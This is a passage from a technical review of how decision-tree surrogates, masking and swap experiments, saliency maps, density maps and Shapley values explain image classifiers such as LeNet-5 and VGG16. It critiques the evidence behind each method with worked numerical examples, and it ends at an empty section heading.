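Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán ran a similar experiment on LeNet-5. They took one decision node at a time, kept the activations that have non-zero weights in that node, set the rest to zero and passed the result to M. They did this for four nodes of the 13.0% tree, with 104, 32, 60 and 48 non-zero weights, and for the sparsest node of the 12.4% tree, which has 20. In a sixth test, they kept the activations with positive weights in one branch of the 11.7% tree.

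The paper reports that in each case the network could then classify only certain classes, and concludes that the tree had found neurons specialised for those classes. The evidence is again a set of coloured grids. None of the six masks comes from the node in the 11.7% tree that uses 32 activations to tell sneakers from bags, so the example that best illustrates the method was not tested by masking.

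When 380 of 400 activations are zero, a network is likely to output only a few different classes regardless of which 20 activations remain, so it matters more whether those are the classes that the tree predicts. Ten classes form 45 possible pairs, so for nodes that separate two classes, the network would be very unlikely to match the right pair repeatedly by luck. However, M's biases produce a fixed output even when all 400 activations are zero. If that output is one of the predicted classes, part of the apparent success comes from the biases rather than from the neurons that the mask keeps. Running M once on a list of zeros would reveal this default output.

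### The edited bag

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also edited an image instead of the network's activations. LeNet-5 and the tree had both classified an oddly shaped bag as a sneaker. The researchers checked which parts of the image feed into the neurons at the sneaker-and-bag node, and noticed that this bag lacked the top left corner that bags usually have. When they drew the corner in, both models classified the image as a bag.

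This experiment has an advantage over the masks, because the edited picture still looks like a bag and its activations are probably close to those that occur when M is used normally. It also tests the original network on a prediction derived from the tree. But the experiment uses only one picture, chosen by the researchers, and they report no comparison edit. Drawing a typical feature of bags on a picture of a bag might help almost any classifier recognize it, with or without these 32 neurons. A stronger test would add the corner to every test bag that LeNet-5 classifies as a sneaker and compare the result with adding the same amount of ink elsewhere.

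### Sufficient and necessary activations

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán conclude that small sets of neurons are "entirely responsible" for certain classes, and Hada and colleagues conclude that the 83% of activations their VGG16 tree does not use are "practically redundant". The masks are not enough to support either conclusion, because keeping a set of activations and removing it are different tests.

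Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, propose a score for each. For a set *S* of activations,

sufficiency = performance with only *S* active / original performance

necessity = 1 − (performance with *S* removed / original performance).

VGG16 classifies 93.2% of the test images correctly. Suppose its accuracy were still 92% with only the 1,366 activations that the tree uses. The sufficiency of those activations would be 0.99. Now suppose its accuracy were 90% with those activations removed and the other 6,826 kept. The necessity of the 1,366 would be only 0.03, and they would be nearly as redundant as the rest. Hada and colleagues report the test that keeps the 1,366 but not the one that removes them.

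The none-to-one-class masks come closer to testing necessity because they remove the activations that favour a class at the node above its leaf. M still assigned some images to that class, so the removed activations cannot have been entirely responsible for those answers. This would be normal for a neural network. According to Barez and colleagues, the circuits that researchers find in networks are rarely sparse, sufficient and necessary at once, and typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

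Whether an activation is redundant also depends on the task. Hada and colleagues adapted a pretrained VGG16 to 16 classes. Pretrained versions of VGG16 have usually learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so many of the unused activations may be useful for recognising things that never appear in these pictures.

### Random masks and unfamiliar activations

Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both scores with those of random sets of the same size, but neither paper on the hybrid trees reports this comparison. If M made the same predictions with almost any 1,366 of its 8,192 activations, the experiment would show that M is robust, but it would not support the tree's particular choice. There is some reason to expect robustness. Hada and colleagues trained VGG16 with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training so that the network learns to work without them. They applied it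 to a large share of the neurons in M's two hidden layers, but not to the 8,192 activations themselves. Many ReLU activations are also zero to begin with, so removing them changes nothing.

The comparison would take little compute, since it only requires running M. If the tree's mask were no better than a random one, it would beat 99 random masks of the same size only once in a hundred such experiments. The failure of the linear classifier's masks partly substitutes for this comparison. It suggests that not every plausible way of choosing activations gives control over the network, but it concerns the all-to-one-class masks, not the test with 17% of the activations.

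A second difficulty is that masking produces lists of activations that no picture would produce. If M then gives a different answer, the cause may be the unusual input rather than the loss of those particular activations. When M still gives the right answer with most of its inputs missing, the unusual input makes the result more convincing.

Being able to control a network's output also doesn't explain how the network normally produces it. A driver can stop a car with the handbrake, but that isn't how cars normally stop. When a mask forces every image into the class "bald eagle", it shows that those activations can determine the answer, but not whether they usually do. Hada and colleagues compare their masks with experiments on mice, in which stimulating about 20 neurons in the visual cortex triggered the same behaviour as a visual stimulus. The comparison is apt, and the mouse experiments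 have the same limitation.

### Trees for single neurons in OthelloGPT

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fitted the single-neuron trees mentioned earlier and tested them with better controls than either paper on the hybrid trees used. OthelloGPT has 25 million parameters and predicts legal moves in Othello, where a player must trap a line of the opponent's pieces between a new piece and an existing one. The paper fitted a separate small tree to each neuron in the model's fully connected layers.

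Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from facts about the board: whether each square is empty, the player's own or the opponent's, which move came last, and which pieces it flipped. The trees have a depth of 4 and were trained on 6,000 games. A path that ends in a high activation gives a rule such as "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is theirs, and the one after that is mine". These rules refer to squares on a board, which avoids the main difficulty with reading the hybrid trees, whose tests refer to other neurons.

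In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons had trees with an R² above 0.7. The remaining 55% either follow no simple rule or follow one that a tree of depth 4 can't express. Singh and colleagues also compared the board facts that each tree tests with those identified from the neuron's input weights. The trees agreed with the weights more closely than two simpler methods did. Because this check uses the network's weights, it is evidence about what the neuron relies on, not only what its activation correlates with.

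Next, in up to seven of the layers, they replaced the activation of every neuron with an R² above 0.7 with its tree's prediction and fed that to the rest of the network. The network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. When they removed the same neurons or replaced them with their average activations, its performance dropped sharply. This drop shows that the network needed these neurons, which makes its accuracy with the trees informative. The VGG16 experiment with 17% of the activations has no such comparison.

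The most careful experiment tested the rules themselves. For each of the 60 squares on which a player can move, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns of three squares, a target and a control, either of which would make the move legal. One might lie along a diagonal and the other along a row. They used the trees to find the neurons that respond to the target and set those neurons to zero. If the trees are right, the network's confidence in the move should fall when only the target makes it legal, and fall much less when only the control does. To keep the comparison fair, they chose patterns equally distant from the centre of the board and decided at random whether the diagonal would be the target or the control.

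They measured how often the probability of the legal move fell below 1%, 5% or 10% of its original value:

| Probability falls below | 48 outer squares: target | 48 outer squares: control | All 60 squares: target | All 60 squares: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of original | 0.077 | 0.0076 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| 5% of original | 0.239 | 0.040 | 0.191 | 0.062 |
| 10% of original | 0.344 | 0.079 | 0.287 | 0.094 |

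On the strictest measure, the effect on the outer squares was ten times as large for the target pattern as for the control. Singh and colleagues left out the 12 squares around the centre after seeing poor results there, so the fairer figure is the ratio for all 60 squares, about four. Either way, the neurons have a specific connection to the patterns in their trees.

The effect is also incomplete: even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of the cases. The neurons that the trees pick out contribute to the prediction but are far from solely responsible for it, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they have missed other mechanisms in the network. They also acknowledge that their method covers only rule-like behaviour, that a rule with five conditions is too long for their trees, and that some computations may be spread over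 groups of neurons.

They also checked whether the network stored the same information redundantly. They trained a linear probe to read the state of each square from the network's activations after layer 5, and it was right 99.4% of the time. They then removed the directions the probe had used and trained a new probe, which was right only 33% of the time. That is chance level for three possible states, so the network had no second copy of the information that a linear probe could find. One could run the same test on VGG16 by deleting the 1,366 activations that the tree uses and fitting a new tree to the remaining 6,826. If the new tree were as accurate as the old one, the deleted activations would be only one of several sets that carry the same information.

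### Swapping activations between inputs

An interchange intervention replaces an activation with the value it has for another input, instead of setting it to zero. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this as a key method for testing whether a simple description captures a network's computation. According to the paper, if the network and the description respond in the same way to matching swaps, this is evidence that the description is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that its parts stand in the same causal relations as the corresponding parts of the network.

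Suppose two small networks add three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Someone proposes that such a network first computes *s* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. Network A has one neuron that computes *a* + *b* and another that copies *c*. Network B has one neuron that copies *a* and another that computes *b* + *c*. Both always give the right total, so we cannot tell them apart by comparing their outputs.

To test the description, we match *s* with the first neuron in each network. For the input (1, 2, 3), we then replace the value of *s* with its value for another input, (4, 5, 6). If the description is correct, *s* is now 4 + 5 = 9 and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

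| | Output for (1, 2, 3) | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 6 | 12 |
| Network A | 6 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Network B | 6 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

The description fits network A but not network B. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures the fit by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the description and the network give the same output. Network A scores 100%. If the inputs are random digits, network B scores 10%, because its output matches the description's only when both inputs have the same *b*. Yet network B's outputs are always correct when nothing is swapped.

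The score depends on the alignment, which is the choice of which part of the network to match with each part of the description. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines causal abstraction relative to an alignment, so a low score may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong one. The quantity *s* might also be spread across many neurons. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) allows for this by matching each part of the description with a set of directions in activation space rather than with individual neurons.

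The claim about sneakers and bags could be tested this way. For a sneaker and a bag that reach the same node of the Fashion-MNIST tree, one would copy the bag's values for the 32 activations into the sneaker's list of 400, then run both the tree and M on the result. The score would be the share of swaps for which the tree and M give the same class, compared with the share when random sets of 32 activations are swapped. To test "entirely responsible" directly, one would keep the sneaker's 32 activations, replace the other 368 with the bag's, and check whether M still classifies the result as a sneaker. All the values would come from real pictures, although the combination might be unusual. Neither paper on the hybrid trees reports such an experiment.

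Testing whether M first separates shoes and bags from clothes would be harder. Someone would have to find neurons inside M that correspond to the tree's root, swap their activations between an image of a shoe and an image of a coat, and check whether M's answers change as the tree predicts.

Researchers can also use swaps in training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduces interchange intervention training, which trains a network to respond to swaps as a chosen description specifies. *CAuSE* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary teacher-student training, in which the student only learns to copy outputs. Interchange intervention training changes the network, so it cannot explain one that must stay fixed. But a similar idea could improve the surrogate. Because M gives an answer for any list of activations, one could add masked and swapped lists to the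 tree's training data, labelled with M's answers. This training would favour splits on *z*₁ over splits on *z*₂ when the network uses only *z*₁.

### Stand-ins with mechanisms of their own

Researchers increasingly study large networks through more readable stand-ins. These stand-ins, including trees, can contain features and mechanisms that the original network lacks, which Barez and colleagues call the proxy fidelity problem. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares such stand-ins to sorting algorithms, since different algorithms can produce the same sorted list.

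The stand-ins are mostly transcoders, which replace some of a language model's layers with sparse approximations. A cross-layer transcoder does this for the fully connected part of every layer at once. Barez and colleagues report that when such a transcoder replaced all of these parts in an 18-layer model, the most likely next word matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make it match exactly on a single prompt, but only by copying some of the original's internal values and adding corrections for the remaining errors. Because the exact match depends on these corrections, it is weak evidence that the mechanisms are the same.

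*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose true mechanism is known, that a transcoder rewrote computations with several successive steps as sums of single-step ones while still matching the model's outputs. For example, a network might decide whether an odd number of three switches are on by comparing the first two and then comparing the result with the third. A surrogate could get the same answers in one step, with a separate detector for each of the four combinations in which an odd number are on. Someone who read only the surrogate would not learn that the network makes an intermediate comparison.

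A stand-in can also lack a mechanism that the original has. Barez and colleagues give the example of a safety check that finds no mechanism for deception in the stand-in, though the original may still have one. Likewise, if a hybrid tree ignored every neuron that responds to skin colour, the network might still use those neurons, and an auditor would have to change them in the network to find out.

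## Saliency maps and the tree's own maps of the image

Masks show which activations affect the class, but people usually want to know which parts of the image matter. Saliency maps are the standard tool for this. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán instead use the tree to make a density map of where in the image a decision node's neurons respond, which they call "much more objective" than saliency maps.

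### Gradients as saliency maps

Let S(*x*) be the score the network gives to one class for the image *x*, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The simplest saliency map is the gradient,

E(*x*) = ∂S/∂*x*.

A saliency map has one number per pixel, the rate at which the score rises as that pixel gets brighter and the others stay the same. The map for a Fashion-MNIST picture has 784 numbers.

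Suppose an image has two pixels and the network's score is

S = 3 max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + *x*₂.

| Image | Score | Gradient for *x*₁ | Gradient for *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ = 0.8, *x*₂ = 0.2 | 2.0 | 3 | −2 |
| *x*₁ = 0.2, *x*₂ = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

For the first image, the ReLU is on and the score is 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, so raising *x*₁ by 0.01 adds 0.03. For the second, the ReLU is off and the score is *x*₂. The second map shows *x*₁ as irrelevant, which is correct for small changes, but raising *x*₁ from 0.2 to 1 would increase the score from 0.8 to 1.4. A gradient map therefore describes the original network's local sensitivity at one input, not how much a pixel contributed to the score or what would happen if someone painted over it.

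The gradient also jumps where a ReLU switches on or off, so two almost identical images on either side of *x*₁ = *x*₂ get completely different maps. Hada and colleagues give artefacts of this kind as one reason for distrusting saliency maps.

Several methods modify the gradient. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, which gives 2.4 and −0.4 for the first image. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero whenever the calculation passes back through a ReLU, which makes cleaner pictures.

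Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, where the hybrid's tree gets its features. For each pattern detector, it averages the gradient over all positions. It then sums the detectors' activations, weighted by these averages, and sets negative values to zero. For LeNet-5, this would turn the tree's 400 activations into a 5 × 5 map.

### The 2018 sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, started from the premise that a map can't explain what a network has learned if it would look the same for a network that had learned nothing. An edge detector illustrates the danger, because it highlights outlines without using any network and its output closely resembles some saliency maps.

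"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the saliency maps before and after. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The networks tested were Inception v3, a large image classifier, and smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

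The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so these methods passed the test. The maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, barely changed however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the signs of the values lost their relation to the original map almost immediately.

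The outline survives because of the multiplication by the input. In a picture with a black background, the product is zero everywhere outside the object, whatever the network has learned. In a simple convolutional network, even the plain gradient picks out edges, because it depends on which nearby ReLUs are on, and that pattern changes at an edge.

Both papers on the hybrid trees cite these tests as evidence that saliency maps can mislead. But two of the best-known methods passed, so the results are evidence against particular methods, not saliency maps in general. Adebayo and colleagues did not intend their paper as a verdict on existing methods. Hada and colleagues also object that an image's map can look much the same for different target classes, and a method that passes both tests could still have this problem.

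### The replies

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of pictures distorted the results. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a good map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may do so too. The two maps can therefore look alike even if the method depends on the network.

They therefore designed tasks where they knew what the map should show. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for the random network.

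This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the network. But this finding does not fully explain the 2018 results, because the plain gradient did change on the original pictures. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that an explanation has to depend on the model, but they suspect the tests are too weak to rank methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give a possible reason for the gradient's good result. One common measure of similarity between two maps depends on how their values vary together within small patches. Two maps of pure noise score near zero on this measure, so a method that outputs noise passes the test easily. Gradients in ReLU networks are noisy, which may explain part of their success.

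Binder and colleagues replaced patches of the image with blurred copies and recorded how the network's output changed. Guided backpropagation predicted these changes much better than the plain gradient did, which reverses their ranking from the randomisation test.

Their other argument divides the network in the same way as the hybrid. Randomising the top layers changes M in M(F(*x*)) but leaves F unchanged. If F does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel for any M, so a faithful map should give it a low value both before and after randomisation. A faithful method's maps can therefore change only to a limited extent in this test. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a VGG-16 and randomised the rest. In their maps, grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant, while faces and the outline of a fish stayed prominent.

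### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the tests, but with more caution. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists weight randomisation as a measure of fidelity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of a VGG16 as a complementary check and acknowledges Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten arbitrarily selected layers, which sometimes include early ones, and also shuffles the image's pixels.

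According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), an explanation must pass both of the 2018 tests, but a method can pass them and still be useless in practice. This requirement is reasonable if any change in the map counts as a pass, but too strict if the map has to change a lot, for the reason Binder and colleagues give.

The wider problem of evaluating saliency maps is still unsolved. Monke and colleagues note that different measures of correctness give conflicting results about which methods are accurate. Their exact trees allow another kind of test. The tree and the network compute the same function, so a method that depends only on the function should give both the same explanation.

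*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a related test by Kindermans and colleagues, which adds a constant to the input without changing the network's output. In the two-pixel example, adding 1 to both pixels of the first image and adjusting the network's bias to compensate leaves the score at 2.0 and the gradient at 3 and −2. The plain gradient therefore passes the test, but gradient × input fails because it changes from 2.4 and −0.4 to 5.4 and −2.4.

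### How much of the picture a neuron receives

The density map uses each neuron's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect its activation. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width:

*r* = 1 + Σₗ (*k*ₗ − 1)*s*₁*s*₂…*s*ₗ₋₁.

Here *k*ₗ is the width of the patch that layer *l* reads, and *s*ₗ is its stride, the distance between neighbouring patches. For the usual LeNet-5, the calculation is:

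| Layer | Patch width | Stride | Adds to the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 5 | 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Convolution | 5 | 1 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

The total is 1 + 15 = 16, so each of the 400 neurons receives input from a square of about 16 × 16 pixels, roughly a third of the 28 × 28 picture. The 5 × 5 grid of positions implies a border of two blank pixels around the picture. Along each axis, the five squares then cover pixels 1–14, 3–18, 7–22, 11–26 and 15–28 of the picture.

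In Hada and colleagues' VGG16, four pooling layers reduce the width from 64 pixels to 4, and 512 detectors at each of the 4 × 4 positions give the 8,192 activations. (With the usual 224 × 224 images, the same layer would have 100,352.) The formula gives a receptive field 196 pixels wide, about three times the width of the picture. The field covers the whole picture even for neurons at the edge of the grid, and the rest of the field falls on blank padding.

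Pixels near the center of a neuron's field usually influence it more than pixels near the edge. For example, with two layers that each read patches three pixels wide, the field is five pixels wide, and its pixels have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to the neuron. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) proves that in many cases the influence follows a bell curve, so most of it comes from a fraction of the field.

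### How the density map works

For a pixel *p*, let *R*ⱼ(*p*) be 1 if *p* is in neuron *j*'s receptive field and 0 otherwise. If *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of neuron *j* at decision node *i*, the density is

Dᵢ(*p*) = Σⱼ |*w*ᵢⱼ|*R*ⱼ(*p*).

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán write that a region with zero density "is not used at all", and that a region with higher density is used more. The first statement is correct for the tree, but the second does not follow. Suppose that, in a row of five pixels, one neuron receives pixels 1 to 3 and has a weight of 2, and another receives pixels 3 to 5 and has a weight of −1. The densities are then 2, 2, 3, 1 and 1. If brightening pixel 3 by one unit raises the first activation by 0.5 and the second by 1, the node's sum changes by 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0, so brightening the pixel with the highest density has no effect on the decision.

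The density map is closely related to a gradient map. If *s*ᵢ is the weighted sum at node *i*, its gradient for pixel *p* is

∂*s*ᵢ/∂*x*ₚ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ ∂*z*ⱼ/∂*x*ₚ.

The density map drops the signs of the weights and replaces each neuron's actual sensitivity with 1 inside its field and 0 outside. If no neuron's sensitivity to any pixel ever exceeds C in size, then C × Dᵢ(*p*) is an upper limit on the size of the gradient of the node's sum with respect to pixel *p*, in any image.

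### Whether the density map is more objective

Anyone with the same tree and network layout will get the same density map. The map needs no baseline image, and all 6,439 training images that reach the sneaker-and-bag node share it, so a researcher cannot pick a flattering example. Because the map is shared, it cannot by itself explain the error on one particular bag, so the experiment with the edited bag was also needed.

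But the plain gradient needs no baseline either, and it does not depend on a surrogate. The density map changes with the tree, and therefore with the researcher's choice of λ and α. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán add that such a map would be impossible without the tree's weights. This is true of a map for one of the tree's decisions, but Grad-CAM also maps the image using the last convolutional layer, with weights from the original M.

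The layout of the network also affects the map. In LeNet-5, the fields of 16 of the 25 positions include the centre of the picture, while only one includes any given corner. If all 400 neurons had equal weights, the density would be 16 times as high in the centre as in the corners. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán report that the map for the node separating trousers from T-shirts is concentrated on the gap between the legs, in the middle of the picture. A map with equal weights would also peak there, so this is weak evidence that the node responds to the gap. The map for the sneaker-and-bag node is more informative, because it is concentrated in the top left, which equal weights would not produce. Dividing each map by the map for equal weights would remove this bias.

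Zero density will rarely rule out much of the image, because the receptive fields of the four corner positions together cover all of it. A node that uses at least one neuron at each corner therefore has no region with zero density.

The map also doesn't show which of the 16 detectors at a position a node uses, since they share a receptive field. A node that used only detectors of bright edges could have the same map as one that used only detectors of dark areas. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán suggest that the neurons in the top left detect ink, but the map supports only the part of that claim about location.

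In the VGG16 that Hada and colleagues used, every receptive field covers the whole image, so every node's density map would be a uniform square. Araujo, Norris and Sim note that the field usually covers the whole image in more recent convolutional networks too. The published density maps are all for LeNet-5. For larger networks, one would have to replace the zeros and ones with each neuron's measured influence, and the result would be much closer to a saliency map.

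### Applying the randomisation tests to the density map

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán report neither of the 2018 tests for their density maps. Hada and colleagues' control experiments do not include a network with random weights or one trained on shuffled labels, and nobody else appears to have tried the tests on a hybrid tree.

The receptive fields would not change in such a test, because they depend only on the layout of the layers. Only the tree's weights could change, so the test would require fitting a new tree to the randomised network's outputs. A network with a random M would probably put most pictures in a few arbitrary classes, and the new tree might have no node for sneakers and bags, so in that sense the method would probably pass.

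The result would be different for trees fitted to the true classes, like Hada and colleagues'. M isn't used to train these trees, so randomising M while keeping F fixed would leave the tree and any map made from it unchanged. Comparing outputs would reveal the problem, because the tree and the randomised M would disagree on most pictures.

With shuffled labels, the method would probably fail when fitting the tree, before any map is made, because a tree with 12 leaves is unlikely to imitate a network that has memorised tens of thousands of arbitrary labels.

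The choice of similarity measure would also matter. Suppose one node gives equal weight to all the neurons in the first, third and fifth columns of LeNet-5's grid, and another does the same for the second and fourth columns. The nodes share no neurons, but because the neurons' receptive fields overlap, the cosine similarity of the nodes' density maps is 0.93, where 1 means the maps have the same shape.

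*qZACH-ViT* (2026) found a similar effect in a different kind of image network. After the researchers randomised all the network's weights, its built-in explanation map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original. But the most important tenth of the image patches in each map overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. A fair test of density maps would compare such rankings, preferably after correcting for the bias towards the centre.

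### Claims about the original network

A plain gradient map describes the original network exactly, because it is the derivative of that network's score. It supports statements such as "a slight brightening of this pixel would lower the sneaker score for this picture" without any transfer argument. It does not show that the network recognised the sneaker by its front. Guided backpropagation does not support even the statement about brightening, because its values are not derivatives of the score.

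The density map supports exact statements about the hybrid, such as that a pixel with zero density cannot affect the decision at a particular node. These statements need not hold for the original network, because M also receives the 368 activations to which the sneaker node gives no weight, and some of these may depend on that pixel. The location of each neuron's receptive field is the same in both, because the hybrid and the network share F. For these two kinds of map, the contrast that Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán draw should therefore be reversed, since the gradient map is guaranteed for the original network and the density map only for the hybrid.

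The density map suggests that the top left of the image matters in general for telling sneakers from bags, a hypothesis that a gradient map of one picture cannot suggest. One could test this on LeNet-5 by making two copies of every test picture that reaches the node, blurring the top left in one copy and an equally large area elsewhere in the other, and counting how often each change makes the network switch between "sneaker" and "bag".

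## Shapley values and the tree

Shapley values are the other tool that Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán contrast with their tree. Unlike a gradient map, Shapley values divide the network's whole score among the features, giving each a positive or negative share.

### The definition

The idea comes from game theory, where players earn a payoff together and have to divide it. Let *v*(*S*) be the payoff that a group *S* of players could earn without the others. With *n* players, the Shapley value of player *i* is

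φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all groups *S* that do not include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of players in *S*. The last bracket is what player *i* adds by joining the group. The fraction before it is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what a player adds, over all orders.

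The Shapley value is the only division of the whole payoff that satisfies three conditions (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*). Players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's shares in two separate games add up to their share in the combined game.

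For a network, the features are the players and *v*(*S*) is the network's output when only the features in *S* are known. Take the two-pixel network from the discussion of gradients, whose score is 3 max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + *x*₂, and an image with *x*₁ = 0.8 and *x*₂ = 0.2. If an unknown pixel counts as black, with a value of 0, the scores are:

| Known pixels | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| *x*₁ | 2.4 |
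| *x*₂ | 0.2 |
| Both | 2.0 |

Pixel *x*₁ adds 2.4 if it comes first and 1.8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2.1. Pixel *x*₂ adds 0.2 if it comes first and −0.4 if it comes second, so its value is −0.1. The two values add up to the score of 2.0.

### What replaces an absent feature

A network needs a number for every input, so we have to choose a value for each unknown feature. If unknown pixels are set to white (1) instead of black, the same image gets −0.3 for *x*₁ and 1.3 for *x*₂, which reverses both signs. Both calculations are correct. Using black explains why the score is 2.0 rather than 0, the score of a black image, while using white explains why it is 2.0 rather than 1.0, the score of a white image.

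One can also fill in the unknown features with values from other examples in the data and average the outputs, instead of using a fixed baseline. One can draw these examples at random, whatever the known features are (independent samples), or only from those that match the known features (conditional samples).

These choices give different answers for the two activations that are always equal, of which the network tests only *z*₁ and the tree only *z*₂. Suppose both activations are 2 on every sneaker and 0 on every bag, half the pictures are sneakers, and the output is 1 for "sneaker" and 0 for "bag". For a picture of a sneaker, the Shapley values are:

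| Replacement | Network: *z*₁ | Network: *z*₂ | Tree: *z*₁ | Tree: *z*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent samples | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional samples | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With zeros or independent samples, each model's Shapley values credit the activation it uses. With conditional samples, *z*₂ gets credit in the network because *z*₂ = 2 implies *z*₁ = 2, and the network and the tree then have identical values. Conditional Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs for inputs that occur, so they cannot distinguish two models that agree on all those inputs. They fail here for the same reason as the transfer argument.

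Independent samples have a different drawback. They include combinations that no picture produces, such as *z*₁ = 2 with *z*₂ = 0. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the first two. Replacing the third independently of the others almost always breaks this relation, so the explanation depends on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data. They call the choice between the two kinds of sample a catch-22.

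Conditional values also depend on which features one counts. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. When both are 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If we add a third feature, C, that always equals B and doesn't affect the output, the values become 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect in general and point out that if B is a sensitive feature and C a harmless-looking copy of it, two fairness audits of effectively the same model can produce different figures.

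### Estimating the values with SHAP

An exact calculation needs the network's output for every subset of features. A Fashion-MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so it has about 10²³⁶ subsets (2⁷⁸⁴). In practice people use SHAP, a method and software package that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They define the payoff with conditional samples, but their general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, assumes that the features are independent and uses independent samples. It therefore estimates a different quantity from the one they define.

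Kernel SHAP switches random subsets of features off, runs the network on each altered input, and fits a linear formula to the outputs:

*g*(*u*) = φ₀ + φ₁*u*₁ + … + φₙ*u*ₙ,

where *u*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it is absent. A subset of *k* features counts in the fit with the weight

(*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*)],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features, a subset of one or three has a weight of 1/4 and a subset of two has a weight of 1/8. The formula also has to match the network exactly when all the features are present and when none are. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values.

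SHAP explanations are surrogates too. Lundberg and Lee treat every explanation of a prediction as itself a model, and *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) classes both Kernel SHAP and LIME as local approximations of the network.

TreeSHAP, a faster method for trees, estimates the averages from the share of training examples that reach each leaf. For the tree that tests *z*₂, it gives *z*₂ a value of 0.5 and *z*₁ a value of 0. These values are correct for the tree but wrong for the network. Computing a surrogate's Shapley values more exactly doesn't fix this kind of error, because they describe the surrogate rather than the network.

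At a single oblique node no special method is necessary. The node's weighted sum is linear, so with independent samples the Shapley value of activation *i* for that sum is

φᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ − average of *z*ᵢ).

In the masking example, the node has weights 2, −3 and 0, and the picture has activations 4, 1 and 8, so the weighted sum is 5. If the average activations are 2, 1 and 5, the average sum is 1 and the Shapley values are 4, 0 and 0. The second activation contributes −3 to the picture's sum, but its Shapley value is 0 because it also contributes −3 on average.

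### What the numbers do not predict

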